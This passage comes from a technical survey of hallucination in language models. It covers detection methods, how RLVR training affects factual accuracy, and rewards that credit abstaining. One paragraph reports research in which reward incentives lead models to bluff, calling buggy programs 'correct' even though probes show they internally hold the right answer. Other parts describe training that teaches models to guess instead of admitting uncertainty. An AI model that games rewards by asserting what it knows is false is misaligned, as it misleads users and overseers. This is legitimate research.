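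*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looks for hallucinations by sampling several more responses to the same prompt and measuring how well they support each sentence of the original. A sentence that the other responses contradict or leave out is more likely to be a hallucination. The method needs neither a search engine nor access to the model's internals.

Comparing responses word for word would exaggerate the disagreement, since "2016" and "It came out in 2016" are different strings with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.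 In the simplest version, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers in group *i*:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose the detector samples ten answers about when the book came out. Four give 2016, three give 2010, two give 2012 and one gives 2014, so the semantic entropy is 1.28. It would be 0 if all ten gave 2016 and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each gave a different year. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers that all gave 2016 would also score 2.30, because the detector would count variety in wording as uncertainty.

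Farquhar and colleagues apply this to a long answer by first splitting the answer into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the policy answers each question several times. A biography with 50 claims can require hundreds of extra answers.

AUROC here measures the probability that the detector assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. At 0.79, the detector would still rank about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

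Neither method can catch an error that the policy makes consistently. If the policy learned from LittleSis that Wildes died in 2023, it may give that year in all ten answers. The samples then agree perfectly and the semantic entropy is 0, as would also happen if all ten answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. Any training that makes a policy's samples more alike would also weaken both methods, whether or not the answers become more accurate.

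### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. In a simple linear probe, *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

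estimated probability of hallucination = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a somewhat larger classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They showed models true and false statements on various topics, and the classifier told the true ones from the false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. The title overstates the result, because the classifier detected false statements, which aren't necessarily lies.

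*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, applied probes to long answers. A language model with web search labeled names, dates and citations in the answers as real or fabricated, and the probes learned to predict those labels token by token. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Web search is needed only to label the training data. Once trained, a probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model has already produced.

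A probe can sometimes catch a consistent error, because its training labels come from outside the model. The model might wrongly answer 2023 every time while its activations resemble those that accompany other wrong answers. But if the model learned the wrong year in the same way that it learned correct ones, there may be no difference for the probe to detect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on one kind of task often performed poorly on others. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which outside users of closed models don't have.

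### Can a detector learn from correct examples alone?

The probes learned from both true and false statements. True statements are much easier to collect because a designer can take them from an encyclopedia, while somebody has to identify the false ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a detector could learn from true statements alone.

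In this framework, the set of true statements is unknown, but the detector has a list of candidate sets that includes it. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would ever produce a given statement. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, all its verdicts are correct.

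A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Let the "statements" be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only those up to some limit are, and the detector doesn't know the limit. The model produces every number, so it hallucinates exactly when there is a limit.

The adversary shows the detector 1, 2, 3 and so on. If all numbers are true, a successful detector must eventually guess "no hallucinations". Suppose it does so after seeing 1 to 100. The adversary now repeats those hundred numbers. The detector would see the same sequence if only the numbers up to 100 were true, so it must eventually switch to "hallucinates". The adversary then continues with 101, 102 and so on until the detector switches back, and repeats the process. Every number eventually appears, so the right answer is "no hallucinations", but the detector keeps switching and never settles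 on it.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting hallucinations in this framework is exactly as hard as an older problem, identifying an unknown language from examples of its sentences. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible if and only if each candidate set contains a finite sample that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate set within it. The set of all whole numbers fails this condition when the other candidates are the whole numbers up to each limit, because any finite sample also fits inside one of those smaller sets. Most collections of interest also fail the condition.

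Labeled errors make detection possible for any list of candidate sets. Suppose the detector eventually receives every possible statement, correctly labeled true or false. It can output "no hallucinations" until it receives a statement that is labeled false and that the model would produce, and "hallucinates" from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, the detector will eventually receive it and switch; otherwise its first output was already correct.

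The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector never has to generalize. It only has to match one of the model's errors to an entry on the list, and there is no limit on how long that entry could take to appear. In practice, designers can label only a small sample of false statements, and they need the detector to recognize others that aren't on the list. The theorem doesn't show that it will, or how many labels it would need.

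The negative result doesn't rule out useful detectors. It applies to a detector whose only evidence is a list of true statements, and which must eventually stop making mistakes, whatever the truth is and whatever order the examples come in. A practical detector can search the web, and its designer may accept 95% accuracy. It also judges particular claims instead of deciding whether a model will ever make a mistake. Still, the argument gives a good reason to include labeled errors in a detector's training data, because true statements alone don't show which other statements are false.

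### HalluHard and the difficulty of checking citations

Detectors that search the web work best on facts that are easy to find. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact even without browsing, because the benchmark's topics are well documented. They built HalluHard to test harder questions, with longer conversations and claims that depend on the details of a source.

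The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model generates the user's two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the three non-programming subjects, the detector extracts claims with citations and checks whether the cited work exists and whether its text supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time.

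To check such details, the detector needs the text of the cited work. In each round of searching, it collects five candidate sources and usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in total, and gives them to a judge, GPT-5-mini. If the judge can't decide, a language model that can browse the web makes the judgment instead.

Programming questions need a different method. A search for a single function call might find nothing just because the model defined that function earlier in its response. The judge therefore checks the whole response for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. One such error makes the whole response count as a hallucination, so the programming rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

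Two graduate students tested the detector by labeling claims from ten responses about research papers, slightly more than 120 claims in all. This took about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. The results show how often each detector agreed with the labels that the students settled on:

| Comparison | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
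| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard detector | 97.0% | 87.9% |

For all three detectors, checking that a work exists is easier than checking what it supports. When checking what a work supports, the HalluHard detector agreed with people more often than SAFE did, but by only seven or eight claims. The HalluHard detector also had slightly better results than the OpenAI model with web search, at about a third of the cost.

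Each of the ten responses had about 12 claims. At an agreement rate of 87.9%, about 79% of responses of that length would contain at least one verdict that the students disagreed with, if disagreements were independent. Some of those disagreements would be the students' mistakes, since the two students agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time.

Fan and colleagues then tested leading models from late 2025. In the following table, the averages cover all four subjects and the last two columns cover only research questions.

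| Model | Average hallucination rate | Cited work missing or misdescribed | Cited work doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A program that looks up citations in a register, like the one Goyal used as a reward, can find only the problems in the third column. Those problems became fairly rare once the models could search, but unsupported claims remained common. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Models also had trouble opening PDFs from search results.

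Web search didn't reduce hallucinations in every domain. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming questions, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions.

These rates differ from the share of statements that are false. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, and a model without web search has to cite everything from memory. A false claim without a citation isn't scored at all. The gap between about 1% on LongFact and 71.8% for GPT-5 on HalluHard comes partly from this different definition of hallucination and partly from harder questions.

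Hallucination rates also rose over the course of a conversation in the three subjects with citations, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. A model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes new ones, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. A detector that checks only the last response would miss where such an error began.

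Reasoning usually lowered the hallucination rate, but more reasoning didn't always lower it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, while the number of different works it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer reasoning often leads to more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong.

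In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but obscure works of art and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, and hallucinated more when it was real. Fan and colleagues think that a model may have seen a few traces of an obscure paper in training, enough to make it guess. Claims about obscure papers are also harder for a detector to check, because a search may find a paper's title and abstract but not the page with the relevant evidence.

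## What training on checkable tasks does to factual accuracy

Most RLVR training uses math, code and format checks, which don't test facts about the world. This training could still change a model's factual accuracy, because each update alters parameters that the model also uses to recall facts. Habits that earn rewards on math problems, such as always giving an answer, could also carry over to other questions. Studies from 2025 found conflicting evidence on whether RLVR makes models less factually accurate, partly because they measured different things.

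### One pair of models, opposite results

Several of these studies compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, but R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to check long answers to six sets of questions. The reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate about 10 percentage points higher than V3's on average. The rate for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, was 13 points higher than for Qwen-2.5-32B, its counterpart without reasoning. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets.

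*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025; published at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*) also found that R1 did worse. The tests were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; HalluQA, which is in Chinese; and HaluEval, in which the model picks the correct answer from two candidates. But *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 did better than V3 on short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

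| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision of long answers (%) | 55.0 | 44.7 |
| Supported claims per long answer | 30.7 | 27.0 |
| Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (%) | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Truthful answers, HalluQA (%) | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| Correct choices, HaluEval (%) | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| Correct answers, SimpleQA (%) | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA (%) | 76.8 | 79.0 |

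Longer answers might explain some of the drop in precision, since a model that adds details will usually include facts it is less likely to get right. This could apply to QwQ, which gave 27.3 supported claims per answer, compared with Qwen-2.5-32B's 21.9. It doesn't explain R1's result, because R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3 and a larger share of its claims were unsupported. GPT-4o still chose R1's answers over V3's 55% of the time, so a judge of general quality can miss a loss of accuracy.

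The HaluEval scores are harder to interpret. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so a lack of knowledge alone wouldn't explain why QwQ scored 29.6% and a small model trained on R1's outputs scored 11.6%. The models may have failed to give a usable answer, or something in the wrong answers may have led the models to choose them.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward. V3 went through its own post-training, so it isn't an earlier version of R1. R1's training also included example answers and, near the end, a reward model for open-ended requests. Li and Ng also report a counterexample, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three of their tests.

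### More answers, right and wrong

A model that declines fewer questions can give both more correct answers and more false ones. Suppose one model answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 25 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 30 right. The second model has higher accuracy (30% against 25%), but it gives 70 wrong answers instead of 25. Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show that R1 made fewer false statements than V3.

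*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted abstentions separately in a test of short factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and R1 left 81. On the questions both models answered, R1's accuracy was 34.6% and V3's was 27.5%, so R1 did more than guess more often. But R1's accuracy was modest on the questions V3 declined.

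OpenAI reported a similar change between two of its reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) tested o1, o3 and the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and published the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the two published rates from 100%, assuming both are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
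|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. About 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with about 25% of o1's. OpenAI noted that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said the cause needed more research. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 hallucinated on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%.

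The reasoning model o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, had a lower hallucination rate on PersonQA (16%) than GPT-4o (30%) or GPT-4.5 (19%). *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a news article, took the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rates from an earlier system card. The higher rates for o3 and o4-mini still attracted a lot of attention as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. PersonQA is an internal test, and Willison (2025), a blogger, could find no further details about it.

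Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide better evidence that training on math can reduce abstention, because they tested the same models before and after training. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong guess. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as math problems with a key number removed. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know.

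Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Another set contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and no model refused more than 16% of them after training. However, the scoring counted a response as a refusal only if it used the exact phrase "I don't know", so it would miss a response that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer.

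When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusal on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable math problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. The 99% refusal rate doesn't show that the model can tell which facts it knows, because all the answerable test questions were about math, and a model that refused every factual question would have looked just as good.

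### Imitation before reinforcement

Yao and colleagues thought the order of training might explain why studies disagreed. They sorted released reasoning models into three groups: those trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning and then reinforcement learning, those trained with only reinforcement learning, and those trained with only fine-tuning. The last group learned by distillation, which means training on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The table gives some of their results, with the comparison model's accuracy first.

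| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
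| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models in the first group improved on both tests. In the other two groups, every model's average across the two tests fell.

The distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so a reward can't have directly caused their losses, although they imitated a model that reinforcement learning had shaped. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in abstention. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a distilled model of the same size left 76 and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Learning to write long reasoning seems to be enough to make a model decline far fewer questions.

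DeepMath-Zero lost some accuracy because it sometimes repeated the same thought until it ran out of space or gave an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. On TriviaQA, 14.7% of its errors involved repetition and 4.3% involved a contradiction. Since it got 65.6% of the questions wrong, these problems affected at most about 12% of all questions, which could account for more than half of the 20-point drop, but not all of it.

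The training barely changed DeepMath-Zero's parameters. On average, they moved less than 1/250 as far as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which became more accurate. So DeepMath-Zero may have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at retrieving or reporting it.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no models themselves and couldn't control the training data or the number of steps. Large companies built the first group as general-purpose models, while researchers trained DeepMath-Zero only on math. The wider range of training data may have preserved the first group's accuracy, with or without the initial fine-tuning.

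### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng offer a mathematical account of why rewarding only the final answer might cause hallucination. Their first argument is about noise. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and suppose that a correct answer produces an update of size *G* and a wrong one produces none. The average update is *pG* and its standard deviation is *G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the ratio of noise to signal is:

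√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

This value is 1 when the policy is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time, so rare successes make training erratic. But the noise does not push the policy toward false statements in particular, and many teams remove the hardest questions before training.

The second argument is that a policy has to keep trying unlikely answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and that this randomness leads to more hallucination. The proof assumes that the policy keeps a minimum probability on untried answers, but doesn't show that training causes it to do so. Tu and colleagues report that, in practice, reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied.

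Third, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so nothing pushes it to change. The same is true of GRPO, where a group of eight wrong answers has no effect. This explains why an existing error persists through training, but not why a model would make new ones.

All three arguments concern the questions in the training set, so they don't explain why a model trained on algebra would become less accurate about biographies. Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This fits the idea that nobody had checked the reasoning during training. However, they selected only cases where R1 did worse, and they had no version of R1 trained with a different reward for comparison.

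### Experiments that start from the same model

In 2026, two groups trained models on factual questions with stored answers and compared each model with the same model before training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and instructed the models to answer without reasoning. An LLM judge compared each answer with the stored one. The group removed any test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so a model couldn't improve its score by memorizing training answers.

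Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from facts that the models already had some chance of producing. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that the trained models gave on their first attempt. On SimpleQA, where the original models were right about 4% to 5% of the time, training made no real difference.

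The hardest questions were the most useful. The original model had failed about 18% of the training questions in all 128 sampled attempts, but training on those questions alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. During training, the model eventually produced some of the right answers, and GRPO then reinforced them. A team that filters out such questions, as many do for math, would lose much of the benefit.

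These models gave only a short answer, so the reward depended on everything they wrote. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied models that reason before answering. Such a model might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer the question correctly. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the false suggestion.

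They trained six models with GRPO and collected false statements from the reasoning in correct responses. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options, and tested the model at several points in training. The score for a false statement was:

average rate of choosing it after the update − rate of choosing it just before

The average score was +4.83 percentage points. For false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, the average was +0.17. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from a general change in the models. The increase persisted through a second pass over the training data, and a small KL penalty reduced it by only about half a point.

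The models learned false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they had left uncorrected. The effect was also larger for questions that few responses got right, as expected, because GRPO gives larger advantages to correct responses when they are rare. So the hard questions that helped most in Yang and colleagues' experiment may also do the most damage when the model reasons before answering.

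Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which became the correct choice. After training had reinforced the false statement, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. Their accuracy on separate test questions rose, so a team that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. A multiple-choice test can't show how often a false statement would appear in an ordinary answer, but the models also gave these statements a higher probability when given the original question.

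Rewards can also teach a model to assert something it has the information to reject. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program was correct. A model that answered "correct" always earned a reward *b*, because the checker couldn't confirm that answer. A model that answered "buggy" earned *r*, but only if it also supplied an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability *p*, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns *pr* on average and the false one earns *b*. With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 1, the honest answer earns more than the false one if *b* is 0.5, but less if *b* is 0.8.

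They tested this comparison in seven setups, using programs, logic puzzles and grade-school math. When *pr* was greater than *b* at the start, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. When *pr* was smaller, most runs ended that way, although a few recovered because training improved the model's success rate quickly enough. Rewarding honesty much more caused the opposite error. With *pr* at three times *b*, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

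In one of the logic setups, after the model had learned to bluff, a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before training could still recover the right answer from the model's activations, even though the model no longer reported it. None of these tasks involved facts about the world, but an unsupported claim in a long answer is similar to the verdict "correct" if it helps the answer pass and nobody checks it.

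### Figures from later models

Recent system cards don't show hallucination rising steadily as developers do more reinforcement learning. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 puts the share of incorrect claims at 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, all reasoning versions. The share of responses with at least one major error followed the same pattern, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Both versions of the GPT-6 Astra announcement that Fortune compared also gave the new model a lower hallucination rate than its predecessor.

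Abstention has changed too, at least at Anthropic. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time on a multilingual test of facts and was wrong 12.1% of the time. On PersonQA, o3 left only about 8% of questions unanswered. The tests have different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reasoning model clearly doesn't have to guess at everything.

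Reasoning often helps current models, as the HalluHard results showed. But those tests compared the same model with and without reasoning, so they measured the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

The link between reasoning models and hallucination that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 is therefore not a general rule. But developers now combine many kinds of training, some aimed directly at factual accuracy, and the system cards don't separate their effects. Math and code rewards could have increased hallucination even in a finished product with a lower hallucination rate, because later training may have reversed the increase.

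## Scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

A checker with a perfect answer key can still train a policy to guess. Suppose a policy assigns a 60% probability to Leon Wildes having published his book in 2016, and the checker gives 1 point for the right year and 0 for anything else. Answering "2016" earns an expected 0.6 points and "I don't know" earns 0, so the policy does better by answering. Answering would still be better if the probability were only 1%. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under pass/fail scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

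GRPO turns this incentive into updates to the model. If a group of eight answers has one lucky correct guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know", the update discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as each wrong answer and strongly encourages the lucky guess.

### The threshold and the penalty

A designer can change this by giving credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" scores 0.75, a policy that is 60% sure should abstain, since answering scores only 0.6 on average. In general, let *p* be the probability that the policy's answer is right and *t* the reward for abstaining. Answering scores higher on average only if *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence threshold for answering.

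Exams more often do this by deducting points for wrong answers, which comes to the same thing. The scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are 1, *t* and 0. Subtracting *t* from each and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, where:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), or equivalently *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The two versions produce identical advantages in GRPO because only relative differences within a group matter.

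No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. But most benchmarks effectively set the threshold at zero. Nine of the ten they examined from popular leaderboards gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its grading instructions an abstention could still score below an answer with factual errors.

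This matters even to developers who train with a different reward, because they use benchmark scores to choose between models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but benchmarks have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt. An unsure model can then guess if wrong answers lose no points and abstain if they lose many, as students do in exams.

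To test this, they checked whether a simple method for reducing hallucination would improve a model's score on a benchmark. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran this method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models, and compared its score with the average score of the same two answers without the consistency check.

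Each cell in the table shows the score without the consistency check, followed by the score with it. *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer, so the scores at *L* = 0 are plain accuracy.

| Model | No rubric, *L* = 0 | No rubric, *L* = 1 | Rubric stated, *L* = 0 | Rubric stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
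| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also removed many errors. GPT-5's share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell from about 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points.

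With the rubric stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at those two penalties, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still far too confident.

Part of this result comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it in the prompt. At *L* = 1, the check helped all four models even when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and it helped three of them more than it did with the rubric. Stating the rubric mainly let the models adjust without the check, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. At *L* = 0, Kalai and colleagues told the models always to guess, so the improvement there came from a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, which replaced the consistency check.

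GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions by default. When given a rubric that counted only right answers, it declined 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its default accuracy had therefore understated how many questions it could answer correctly. However, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be for them, so a model also needs to behave sensibly when nobody states a rubric.

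### Training with three rewards instead of two

The open-rubric experiment tested finished models, while *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) put the penalty into the training reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

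Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. A pass/fail reward treats all eight alike, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. With three rewards, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If some answers are right, abstentions get a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones and a negative advantage when the reverse is true. The group therefore provides a rough estimate of whether the policy is more than 50% likely to be right on that question.

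TruthRL trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In one setting the models relied on memory, and in the other they also received retrieved documents. The table gives the percentages of questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly, averaged over the four sets. They declined to answer the rest.

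| Model and setting | Before training: right / wrong | Pass/fail reward: right / wrong | Three rewards: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, memory only | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, memory only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

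Pass/fail training nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 10.3 points and wrong answers by 28.9 to 57.7 points. In three of the four rows, accuracy also fell below that of the untrained model, so the policy had learned to decline some questions it could have answered.

Still, the abstentions were linked to question difficulty. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained with three rewards declined to answer 84.5%, while the one trained with pass/fail rewards gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

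In another version, the team sampled 256 responses to each training question beforehand and, where none was right, rewarded abstaining with 1 instead of 0. This lowered the overall score on CRAG (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the policy improved. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a policy can learn to answer some questions it had failed in every sampled attempt.

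### Abstaining too often

With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested different values of *a* when training two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option.

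| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined (%) | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

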